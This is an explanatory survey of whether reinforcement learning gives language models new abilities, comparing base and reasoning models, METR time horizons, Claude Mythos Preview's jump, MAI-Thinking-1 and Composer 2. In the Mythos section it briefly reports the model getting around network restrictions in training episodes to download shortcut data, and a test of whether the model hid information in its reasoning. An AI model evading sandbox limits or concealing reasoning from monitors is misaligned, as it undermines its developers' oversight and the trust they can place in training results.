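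Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer outputs, but claims that training also expands what models can do, making some tasks possible that "any amount of test-time compute" could not have achieved before. It gives many software tasks as examples, but no comparison with a starting checkpoint.

The article also notes that later models need fewer tokens for the same result. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. An ability that first appears in long answers and later in short ones doesn't depend on length alone. But GPT-5.2 may have had a better base model, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the saving.

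Longer outputs can also mean that a model is doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on the same task from using more on a task that would also take a person longer. Only the first raises the model's cost as a share of what a person would charge. The distinction matters for forecasts about newer models, but it doesn't affect Ord's Claude figures, because both models answered the same questions. The article's charts use invented data to illustrate what its author suspects happened in 2025.

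Ord compared o1's gains from reinforcement learning with its gains from more thinking, which doesn't require guessing its starting model. On the chart in OpenAI's o1 announcement, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in thinking raised it from about 20% to 80%. Based on the difference in slope, Ord estimates that matching a hundredfold increase in thinking takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks the chart has too few points to support that figure and notes that a newer training algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO in a smaller experiment. If o1's answers grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, some of the gain on the training curve came from longer answers.

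### Time horizons with eight attempts

The nonprofit METR tests AI systems mainly on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. A horizon of 39 minutes therefore refers to tasks that take an expert 39 minutes, though the model may finish them much faster.

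In the online discussion of Yue and colleagues' paper that also produced the gpt-4-base experiment, a participant recalculated these horizons using pass@8.

| Measure | GPT-4 | o1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 5 minutes | 39 minutes | 7.8 |
| pass@8 | 24 minutes | 151 minutes | 6.3 |

The lead of o1 over GPT-4 shrinks only a little as both models get more attempts. On a logarithmic scale, about 90% of the improvement remains at eight attempts. If o1 had only become more reliable at tasks that GPT-4 could sometimes do, its lead should have shrunk more. Taken at face value, the small drop suggests that something more than reliability improved, although more reliable individual steps could have the same effect on tasks this long.

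But eight attempts are too few to test the sharpening account. The small Qwen base models typically needed tens or hundreds of attempts to overtake their trained versions. If GPT-4 solved a task in 1% of attempts, it would have only a 7.7% chance of solving it within eight, so most such tasks would look impossible for it.

The comparison uses pass@8 because METR ran each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. With only eight runs, the pass@8 formula has just one set of eight to use. The estimate is therefore noisy, because one lucky run can change a task's score from complete failure to complete success.

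Allowing even eight attempts can also change which model looks better. Claude 3.7 had a longer horizon than o1 at pass@1 but a shorter one at pass@8. This comparison doesn't show what reinforcement learning did to either model, because they come from different companies.

GPT-4 is also a poor choice of starting model. OpenAI released it in March 2023, 14 months before GPT-4o, which is more likely to be o1's ancestor. Better pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have raised o1's horizon at every number of attempts, and the participant listed a better base model as one possible reason the pass@8 ratio stayed so high. In that case, sharpening could still explain what reinforcement learning itself did.

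### If the pairing is wrong

All three estimates assume that the older model can stand in for the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning began. They overstate what reasoning training added if that checkpoint was better than the older model, and understate it if the checkpoint was worse.

If o1 started from a model already as good as GPT-4o would be with three times the pretraining compute, its compute-equivalent gain on GPQA Diamond would have to be divided by three, from 9 to 3. Ho and Berg call GPT-4o and o3 their most speculative pair, because OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1.

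Scores that Epoch AI published in 2026 for its combined index of benchmarks show how much this choice matters.

| Supposed starting model | Reasoning model | Starting score | Reasoning score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | o1 | 129.1 | 142.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | o3 | 129.4 | 147.1 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | o3 | 137.5 | 147.1 | 9.5 |
| Claude 3.6 | Claude 3.7 | 134.3 | 141.8 | 7.5 |
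| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | DeepSeek-R1 | 137.1 | 139.7 | 2.6 |

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 removes almost half of o3's apparent gain. The last row certainly pairs the wrong models, because DeepSeek released that version of V3 two months after R1. Someone who knew only that both models descended from V3-Base might have chosen this pair and found a gap less than half as large.

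Ord says that a better starting model than Claude 3.6 would only strengthen his conclusion, and he is right about the percentages. If the true starting model scored 4 points higher on MATH at 3.6's length, the gain at equal length would fall from 6 points to 2, and longer answers would account for 28 of the remaining 30. But his claim that reinforcement learning unlocked the gain from longer answers would be less secure. If the better model had been trained on long worked solutions in mid-training, it might already have been able to use a long answer before reinforcement learning began.

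The time-horizon ratio depends on which models are paired and which tasks are used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and different testing software, which lowered the estimates for the older models. The table combines these newer estimates with METR estimates collected in Wikipedia's article *METR*.

| Supposed pair | Original estimates | Version 1.1 estimates |
|---|---|---|
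| GPT-4 and o1 | 5.4 to 41 minutes (7.6 times) | 3.5 to 38 minutes (10.9 times) |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 9.2 to 41 minutes (4.5 times) | 6 to 38 minutes (6.3 times) |
| Claude 3.6 and 3.7 | 30 to 56 minutes (1.9 times) | 20 to 60 minutes (3.0 times) |

Comparing o1 with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 lowers the ratio by about 40% in both versions. Changing the tasks raises the ratio between GPT-4 and o1 from 7.6 to 10.9, a larger change than moving from pass@1 to pass@8 made in the informal check. METR's margins of error are also wide, ranging from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 in the new version. A useful update would also compute pass@8 for GPT-4o, although eight attempts would still be too few.

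Analysts can compare trends across many models instead of choosing pairs, so that one wrong guess about a model's ancestor can't invalidate the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits one line to ordinary models and another to reasoning models. On three of four measures, reasoning models showed a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts at submitting code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. But, as the report acknowledges, heavier reinforcement learning, longer thinking and visible reasoning steps arrived within a few months of each other, so the trends can't be used to separate their effects.

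### Switching reasoning on and off

Many newer models let the user turn reasoning on or off, which removes the problem of ancestry because the weights are the same in both settings. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) examines a conversational quality called "warm restraint". Reasoning models scored 1.9 to 2.7 points lower on it than separately trained chat models. But when 11 models were each tested with reasoning on and off, none scored significantly lower with it on, and three scored significantly higher. The drop between separately trained models therefore probably came from other differences between them.

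Reasoning doesn't always help on checkable tasks either. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters of text. Given one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning off than on, while Gemma4-31B scored almost the same either way on four tasks it had nearly mastered. *SyntaxBench* attributes this to long chains of thought, which can introduce formatting mistakes into an answer when the task is already easy.

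These experiments measure what a trained model gains from writing out its reasoning. They don't measure what reinforcement learning added, because turning the reasoning off changes only how the model uses its weights and doesn't undo the changes that training made to them. For example, Claude 3.7 without extended thinking still did better than Claude 3.6.

A model may reason in its answer even without a separate reasoning stage. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) looked for signs of reflection in Qwen3-8B, which can answer directly or reason first, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a reasoning mode. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B's direct answers were 2.7 times as long as the older model's. On MATH500, they contained 113 reflective tokens, compared with none in the older model's answers. Qwen3-8B learned to reason mainly by distillation, so supervised training, as well as reinforcement learning,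 can carry the habit over into direct answers.

Some developers want this carry-over. *TACLer* (2026) trains a model by reinforcement learning in both modes at once and argues that learning from long reasoning can improve the model's short answers. If it does, the score with reasoning off also rises, so the gap between the two settings understates what the training achieved.

Models may still reason a little when thinking mode is "off". *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five families of leading models with thinking mode on and off, but the lowest setting available for Gemini 3 Flash still allowed a small amount of reasoning. The families also used different amounts of reasoning with thinking mode on, so a larger effect in one family could reflect more reasoning.

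The gap between the settings can also exaggerate the effect of reinforcement learning. A developer may train the "off" mode to answer briefly, and its answers could be worse than the starting checkpoint's would be if it were asked to work step by step. Suppose the starting checkpoint scores 40%, and the trained model scores 30% with reasoning off and 70% with it on. Switching reasoning on adds 40 points, but training added only 30. If the "off" score were 55% instead, the switch would add 15 points, half of what training added.

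## Claude Mythos Preview: one jump in ability, two explanations

Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, because of its skill at cyberattacks. It scored well above the trend of the company's earlier models. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, was already a reasoning model, so comparing the two can't show what reasoning training adds to an ordinary model. Some observers attribute the jump to reinforcement learning on cybersecurity and coding, and others to a larger pretraining run. Anthropic has released neither the base model nor figures for the computing power it used for each stage.

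### The size of the jump

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduced the company's own version of Epoch AI's combined index. The index uses a statistical model to estimate each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The trend line uses each Claude model's best-scoring setting.

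Nine days later, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line through eight earlier models, ending with Opus 4.6. The line rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line, equal to roughly five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above it, which is within the margin of error.

The Mythos Preview card gives the jump as the ratio of the slope after a chosen date to the slope before it. The ratio ranges from 1.86 to 4.3 across three choices of date, and much of that range arises because the same jump produces a steeper slope over a shorter period. If every earlier model lay on the line and the last one was 5.8 points above it, the slope over the final T years would be 13.6 + 5.8/T points per year. That is 3.6 times the old slope of 13.6 if T is two months, but only 1.9 times if T is six months. The distance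 above the line is therefore more useful, although it is also uncertain, because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to measure the model precisely and found that the score depended on which ones it included.

The next model in the series, Claude Mythos 5, was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports a score of 161.3, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview. The old line rises by 2.3 points in the 63 days between the two announcements, almost exactly the difference between the scores. The error ranges are several points wide, so such close agreement is partly luck, but it fits Anthropic's description of the old trend as "simply shifted up".

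### The case for reinforcement learning

In April 2026, a researcher with no inside information guessed that Anthropic had used RLVR to train the model on cyberattacks. Cybersecurity suits the method well because there is plenty of public software to attack, checking whether an attack worked is much easier than inventing one, and Anthropic already had isolated test systems for training coding agents. The researcher thought that gains were largest in cyberattacks, substantial in software engineering and smaller elsewhere, and argued that sharp improvements in one skill usually come from targeted training. In the researcher's own work, small models given good training tasks and some worked solutions had reached levels that once required trillion-parameter models.

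The researcher gave pretraining some credit. They thought Mythos Preview probably had more than 10 trillion parameters, but that its size brought only broad, modest gains.

The improvement in cyberattacks was large. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine in several hundred attempts, and Claw Times reports that Mythos Preview produced 181. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well a model exploits known flaws. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. It is less clear whether the model was much better at finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at it and companies were spending far more on the search.

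But Anthropic denied the specific guess. It wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" (quoted in Claw Times), and attributed them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If that is accurate, there was no dedicated cybersecurity training, but reinforcement learning could still be the main cause, since practice at writing and debugging code may carry over to attacking it.

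The model may also have had unintended practice. Anthropic found that in about 0.01% of training episodes, it got around network restrictions and downloaded data that gave it a shortcut to the task. One outside estimate, accurate only to the nearest power of ten, puts the number of episodes at 100 million, which would mean about 10,000 successful evasions. If the model used the same few tricks each time, it may have learned little from them.

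Comparing two checkpoints of Mythos Preview gives stronger evidence than comparing it with Opus 4.6, because the two checkpoints probably share a base model. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February, so pretraining was presumably over by then. According to Epoch AI, an early internal checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, two or three months ahead of the trend, and the April version was much stronger. If the two do share a base model, perhaps half of the seven-month lead appeared during later training, though the error ranges are wide. That training could have included fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning.

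### The case for a larger pretraining run

Supporters of the pretraining explanation point first to factual recall. A bigger model trained on more text should remember more obscure facts, and RLVR on code does little to reward learning them. Anthropic tested its models on three sets of factual questions without web access, and Mythos Preview had the best net score on all three.

The net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, so a model can raise it without knowing anything more. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 40 wrong and declines 10, for a net score of 10. If it learns to decline 20 of the questions it was getting wrong, its score rises to 30. Anthropic interprets the result as better calibration, meaning that the model is better at judging when it knows the answer, which later training can teach. The share of correct answers when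 every model has to guess would be a better test of what pretraining added.

Mythos Preview also cost five times as much as Opus 4.6, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The higher price suggests a larger model, but price is only loosely related to size, as the 80% cut in o3's price shows.

The third argument is based on Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic openly ranked Opus 4.7 below Mythos Preview. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi says that Opus 4.7's return to the earlier trend supports the view that Mythos Preview was above trend because it was larger. If better reinforcement learning had caused the jump, the argument goes, Anthropic could have applied it to Opus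 4.7 too.

Perhaps it could, but there is no evidence that it did. The two releases were nine days apart, so Anthropic may have trained the models in parallel with different methods. Natural 20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* also quotes the company as having experimented during training with "efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, one of the skills in question. How much this lowered the overall score depends on how many cybersecurity benchmarks the index contains.

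### Were the gains concentrated?

Both explanations rely on the pattern of gains, so it matters whether cybersecurity stands out. The scores below come from Anthropic, the security company Adaptive Security, and a discussion thread, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, that quotes the system card. A gain of 3 points means more at 91% than at 50%, so the last column compares the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate).

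| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55.3 | 55 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 65.4% | 82.0% | 16.6 | 2.4 |
| CyberGym (reproducing known software flaws) | 67% | 83% | 16 | 2.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.3% | 94.5% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 83.7% | 86.9% | 3.2 | 1.3 |

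Mathematics improved by far the most, and CyberGym improved about as much as ordinary command-line work. The USAMO has only six problems, so its odds are a rough guide. Adaptive Security reports that OpenAI's best model scored 95.2% on the USAMO, so some of the gain was catching up with a rival. CyberGym probably understates the cyber gain, because Epoch AI thinks it is close to its practical ceiling. The improvement on the Firefox test was enormous, so whether cybersecurity stood out depends on the benchmark.

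The cyber gain also looks less exceptional when measured in months. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's cyber trend (range 3 to 13 months) and about five months ahead of Anthropic's overall trend. Given that range, the cyber lead could be the same size as the overall lead or smaller, although the two trends cover different models and may rise at different speeds.

### What the pattern can and can't reveal

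If targeted reinforcement learning were the only change, gains should be largest on tasks that resemble the training tasks and have checkable results, and knowledge of obscure facts should barely change. If only pretraining had grown, most subjects should improve somewhat, including those a program can't grade, and the base model should already be better. Most of the published facts fit either explanation.

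| Observation | If reinforcement learning was the main cause | If a larger pretraining run was the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Much better exploit development | A program can check success and reward it | Exploits take many steps, so a small gain in general reliability has a large effect |
| Better net scores on factual questions | The model learned to decline when unsure | The model remembers more facts |
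| Opus 4.7 and 4.8 stayed on the old line | They had different or less training on the relevant tasks | They probably had a smaller base model |
| Mythos 5 stayed on the shifted line | Anthropic reused its new training methods | Anthropic reused or matched the larger base |

The explanation in the first row for a general improvement has some support from Anthropic's security researchers. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were most concerned that the model could turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine them into complete attacks. Reliability at every step helps with tasks of that kind, whichever stage of training it came from.

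A larger base model can also make reinforcement learning work better, in which case both explanations are right. If the larger model solves a type of training problem in 1% of attempts and the old one in 0.1%, about nine times as many groups of 16 attempts contain a success to learn from. Nearly all of the improvement would appear during reinforcement learning, and only on the tasks it covered, yet the same training might have achieved little with the old base model. As with Qwen3-235B, the contributions of the base model and the training don't simply add up.

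The overall trend is even weaker evidence about the cause. Imagine an index that averages ten benchmarks. Targeted training that adds 20 points on three of them raises the average by 6, and so does a larger base model that adds 6 points on all ten. Anthropic's index is more complicated than an average, but it also reduces each model to one number. Its trend line relates that number to the release date, and every model on the line may reflect changes in pretraining, data and reinforcement learning together. If a model is above the line, something improved faster than usual, but Anthropic accepts that its slope measurement "does not, on its own, tell us why".

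A model's score can also change when its ability hasn't. On a test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model, Anthropic measured average speedups of 51 times for Opus 4.7 and 33 times for the newer Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, though its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. A habit of stopping early can therefore look like lost ability in the average, and training that removes the habit could look like it added new ability.

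### What Anthropic has disclosed

When Anthropic looked for the cause of the jump, it was checking whether AI systems were speeding up its own research, and it concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research. It interviewed the people involved and gave outside reviewers more detail, but withheld the specifics from the public as "research-sensitive". The human research could have produced a better pretraining method, a better way of running reinforcement learning or a new source of data.

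The card describes training in equally general terms, mentioning public and private data, text generated by other models, and "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". The card for Mythos 5 repeats this almost word for word, and gives neither the model's size nor the computing power used for each stage.

The most useful later disclosure came with the release of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, when Anthropic said it had intentionally avoided training that model, and Opus 4.8 before it, on cyber tasks. Opus 5 still came close to Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. The two seem fairly close in general ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 rates it no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, while *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as better than Fable 5 at many tasks. Targeted training would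 produce a large gap in one skill between otherwise similar models. But Mythos 5 may also be larger, and Anthropic has not disclosed whether it trained Mythos 5 on cyber tasks. Anthropic reports a similar gap between Opus 5 and the later Mythos 5.1 but does not explain the cause.

### What would decide between them

Anthropic could test the pretraining explanation by giving the base models of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same problems, with many attempts at each. If Mythos Preview's base model solved far more of them, pretraining or mid-training contributed to the jump. Scores from before, during and after Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning would show what that stage added, provided no fine-tuning came in between. To separate the effect of the model's size from that of the training method, Anthropic would also need to apply the same reinforcement learning to the older base model.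 Opus 4.7 may be close to the resulting model, but only Anthropic knows how similar its training was.

Anthropic has already used the Mythos Preview base model to test whether the model hid information in its chain of thought. It fine-tuned the base model on 9,000 mathematics solutions from reinforcement learning, either in their original wording or paraphrased. The two versions performed about equally well, so information hidden in the wording probably contributed little to performance. Anthropic drew 16 answers per question, enough to calculate pass@16, but reported only average accuracy. Both versions had also learned from a checkpoint that had completed most of its reinforcement learning, so they can't substitute for the model before reinforcement learning.

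Outsiders may be able to test the reinforcement learning explanation without Anthropic's help. The researcher who proposed it expected that similar training could bring existing open models to about the same level of cyber skill within a year. If a developer did this with a much smaller base model, that would show the skill does not require a pretraining run as large as Mythos Preview's. The developer would have to avoid training on Mythos Preview's outputs, because distillation could pass on abilities that came from its larger base model.

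## MAI-Thinking-1 and Composer 2: developers who report the training run

Anthropic has the checkpoints that could explain Mythos Preview's jump but has not published a comparison of them. Two other developers of trillion-parameter models have described their reinforcement learning in much more detail. Microsoft built MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) without text written by other reasoning models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built Composer 2 (March 2026) on the open model Kimi K2.5.

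Cursor's result is more relevant to the dispute. During reinforcement learning, Composer 2's average score and its best score out of several attempts both improved, which Cursor presents as evidence against the sharpening account. But Cursor does not say how many attempts it allowed, and that number could change what the result means. Microsoft started from a cleaner base model but reports only single-attempt scores.

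### What Microsoft kept out of its base model

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for each token. Pretraining used 30 trillion tokens of code, web pages, books and papers, and mid-training used another 3.55 trillion from the same sources. Microsoft added no text written by language models at either stage. It also filtered AI-written text out of its web data and excluded Hugging Face.

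The filtering makes it less likely that the base model learned from earlier reasoning models, but doesn't rule it out. The web pages run to September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1 with its chains of thought visible. Microsoft says only that it made "an effort" to remove AI-generated content.

The base model had still been trained on a great deal of human reasoning. Pretraining repeated about 300 billion tokens of high-quality mathematics more than five times on average. The mid-training mix was 55% code and 35% science and mathematics, and Microsoft selected documents for it partly by how much reasoning they contained. Microsoft says the purpose was to build a strong foundation for reinforcement learning. So when it says that reinforcement learning began with "no prior exposure to reasoning traces", it means the kind of text that reasoning models write. A base model trained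 on millions of textbook solutions could already have learned many of the methods that reinforcement learning later made reliable.

### The scores Microsoft reports

Microsoft calls each reinforcement learning run a "climb". It trained three specialist models, one for science, mathematics and competitive programming (the STEM climb), one for software engineering and tool use (the agentic climb), and one for helpfulness and safety. The STEM climb used more than 5 million problems. The agentic climb included 265,617 software tasks that Microsoft built from code changes on GitHub, each with automated tests.

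The runs lasted thousands of steps. Microsoft's report shows the starting scores and exact step counts only in charts, and its charts of benchmark progress all show pass@1. The report gives exact scores for the finished model, which went through further training after the specialists were trained.

| Benchmark | MAI-Thinking-1, average accuracy |
|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 97.0% |
| AIME 2026 | 94.5% |
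| LiveCodeBench v6 (competitive programming) | 87.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 73.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 52.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 46.0% |

Microsoft reports no results at large k, but the finished model's coverage of AIME 2025 can be worked out from its average score of 97.0%. If it had never solved one of the 30 problems, its average could have been at most 96.7%, so it must have solved all 30 at least once. By the same reasoning, it solved at least 29 of the 30 problems on AIME 2026.

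Microsoft does not report the base model's coverage. Giving the mid-trained model 1,024 attempts at each problem would have taken fewer answers than five training steps, which typically used at least 7,040 answers each. The full run lasted thousands of steps.

Microsoft didn't give its base model ordinary benchmarks because it considers the scores too sensitive to formatting. Instead, it measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen, including worked solutions to advanced mathematics problems. On the mathematics text, its model scored 0.384 bits per byte, about the same as the base version of Kimi K2 at 0.385 (lower is better). Like the perplexity test on Qwen, this doesn't measure how often the model would find the key idea by itself.

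### Why the start and end of the run are hard to compare

The early part of the STEM climb resembles R1-Zero's training, and Microsoft used DeepSeek's prompt. But Microsoft then repeatedly interrupted the climb for what it calls self-distillation. It collected about a million successful answers from the run, fine-tuned a mid-trained checkpoint on them, and resumed reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model. It did this to change the prompt format, to recover when training became unstable, and to transfer the model's progress to a newer base model.

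Self-distillation onto the same base model does little harm to the test. The answers come from the model's own reinforcement learning, so no outside teacher adds new methods. Moving to a newer base model is a bigger problem. Suppose the first base model starts at 10% and reaches 60%. Microsoft then fine-tunes a better base model on the first model's answers, and further reinforcement learning takes it to 80%. The curve rises by 70 points, but some of the last 20 may come from better pretraining. Microsoft's chart of the STEM climb marks several such changes. A clean comparison would need two checkpoints from a stretch between changes, or a separate test of each new base model.

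The finished model provides an even less pure test of reinforcement learning. Microsoft combined the three specialists by fine-tuning one model on their answers, then ran a short final round of reinforcement learning, mainly on safety and style. The fine-tuning is distillation from several teachers, so the finished model's coverage could bring together problems that different specialists had learned to solve.

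Some of the improvement may also come from allowing longer answers, as in Yang's comparisons of open models. Microsoft raised the limit on answer length in stages from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 during the run, so the model may have completed answers that the earlier limits would have cut off.

Microsoft also tried to stop the model's answers from becoming too alike. GRPO limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. Microsoft loosened this limit when the model's choice of tokens became less random than a target, and tightened it when the choice became more random. With Microsoft's usual settings, the limit could vary between 2.5 and 5 times the old probability. This should help preserve coverage, although Wu and colleagues found that a model's answers can become more alike even when its choice of individual tokens doesn't become less random.

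One of Microsoft's experiments suggests that the model lost some variety. When Microsoft fine-tuned a checkpoint on answers from only the last stage of a run, later reinforcement learning went less well than when the answers came from a range of strong checkpoints. Microsoft suggests that the range gave the model more varied approaches to explore. If so, the last checkpoint's approaches had become less varied, as the sharpening account predicts, but Microsoft did not measure this directly.

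### Which problems the model practised on

During training, the model first tried each problem 16 times. If it solved the problem in 5% to 80% of those attempts, Microsoft drew a full group of 128 answers and used the problem only if 10% to 80% of them were correct. A problem the model solves in 5% of attempts passes this filter at most about 1% of the time, and one it solves in 1% of attempts almost never does.

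Microsoft's filter used the current model's success rate, so the problems it let through changed as training went on. At any given moment, Microsoft was reinforcing answers that the model could already produce fairly often, which looks like sharpening. But a problem that the base model almost never solved could enter training later, once practice on easier problems had raised the model's success rate on it to 10%. Over thousands of steps, the model could learn to solve problems far too hard for the base model. This was less likely in Mistral's training, because Mistral had used smaller models to choose the mathematics problems.

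Microsoft could check whether this happened by giving the original base model problems that entered training only near the end, with 1,024 attempts at each. If the base model solved most of them, training mainly made existing abilities more reliable. If it failed on many, training had gradually built the ability to solve them.

Microsoft publishes examples of how MAI-Thinking-1's reasoning changed. One AIME 2025 problem asks about triples of numbers whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. An early, weaker version of the model wrongly assumed that two numbers not divisible by 3 can have the same remainder after cubing only if they had the same remainder before, so it solved an easier problem than the one it was given. A later version recognised that the cube of any number not divisible by 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 8 when divided by 9, and used this in its solution.

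The later solution uses a better method, but the base model may already have been capable of it. The fact about cubes is standard number theory that probably appeared in the pretraining data, and one failed attempt doesn't show that the early version never used that fact. Searching a thousand of the early version's answers for it would be a much better test.

In the agentic climb, later versions of the model ran unit tests (small programs that check one part of a larger program), while an early version made only basic checks. Public code contains many unit tests, so the model probably already knew what they were and learned through reinforcement learning to use them more often. Microsoft also found that including STEM problems in the agentic climb improved the model's software engineering. General habits could explain this improvement, as they could explain the result of Mistral's experiment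 with programming and mathematics.

### What Composer 2 started from

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model specialised for software engineering. Used as an agent, such a model reads and edits files, runs commands and searches a codebase, sometimes taking hundreds of actions before it submits a change. Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token.

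Before reinforcement learning, Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large, mostly code dataset, extended the amount of text the model could handle, and then briefly fine-tuned it on coding tasks. The starting checkpoint for the test is therefore the fine-tuned model, not Kimi K2.5 itself. Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 its base model but doesn't specify, in its account of the training, whether it used the finished release or an earlier checkpoint. If it used the finished release, the model had already been through Moonshot AI's reinforcement learning.

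Cursor's results table gives scores for Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 but not for the checkpoint between them. Where the table lists two scores for Kimi K2.5, Cursor measured the first with its own software and Moonshot AI reported the second.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor's own engineers) | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (software bugs in several languages) | 65.1 / 73.0 | 73.7 |
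| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 / 50.8 | 61.7 |

Continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all contributed to these gains, and the size of the gains depends on the software around the model. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scores 8.6 points higher than Kimi K2.5 running in Cursor's software, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Moonshot AI reported for Kimi K2.5. Cursor trained Composer 2 with the same tools it uses in its product, so part of the improvement on CursorBench, where Composer 2 gained most, may come from learning to use those tools well.

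### The best-of-K result

Cursor's most useful evidence is a chart of the model's performance during reinforcement learning. The average result and the best of K attempts both rose steadily on held-out tasks and CursorBench. Because the chart covers only the reinforcement learning stage, it avoids the main problem with comparing Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5.

Cursor concludes that reinforcement learning both shifted probability among solutions the model already had and improved its coverage of correct solutions. Rush writes more cautiously in *A technical report on Composer 2*, a summary on Cursor's website, that the result suggests the model is "learning new solution paths".

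How strongly the chart supports this depends on K, but Cursor gives neither K nor the size of the gains in its discussion of the result. If K is small, sharpening alone would raise both curves. For example, if reinforcement learning raises the success rate on a task from 5% to 40%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 34% to 98%, even though the starting model could already solve the task. With 256 attempts, the chance is over 99.9% both before and after. Cursor may well have used a small K, because attempts by a coding agent are slow and expensive.

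Best-of-K can also rise without the model solving any new task, if attempts are scored on more than pass or fail. Cursor's rewards depend on whether the code is correct, whether it is concise and whether it follows good practice. If the best attempt at a task goes from correct but clumsy to correct and tidy, best-of-K rises while coverage stays the same. Cursor writes about coverage of correct solutions, which suggests that it counted successes, but its description fits either measure.

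There are still good reasons why Composer 2 might have avoided the losses that Yue and colleagues found. Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice, which should limit the overtraining that Chen and colleagues blamed for such losses. Cursor also used harder tasks more often in the later stages of training.

The tasks also differ. A typical CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, and the model has to get many steps right in one attempt. Making each step more reliable could therefore expand coverage, as in the search experiment by Zhai and colleagues.

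The attempts may also have become longer during training. When Composer 2 fills its context window, it writes a summary of its work and continues from that. Reinforcement learning rewarded these summaries along with the rest of the attempt, and the model often summarises several times on hard tasks. An attempt late in training may therefore involve much more work than an early one, so a comparison at equal token budgets would be fairer.

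### How pretraining affected reinforcement learning

Cursor also tested whether better pretraining leads to better reinforcement learning. It took a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, and continued its pretraining with three amounts of computation. It then gave each version the same small round of fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning run. Versions with a lower loss after fine-tuning, meaning they predicted text more accurately, earned a higher reward after a fixed number of reinforcement learning steps.

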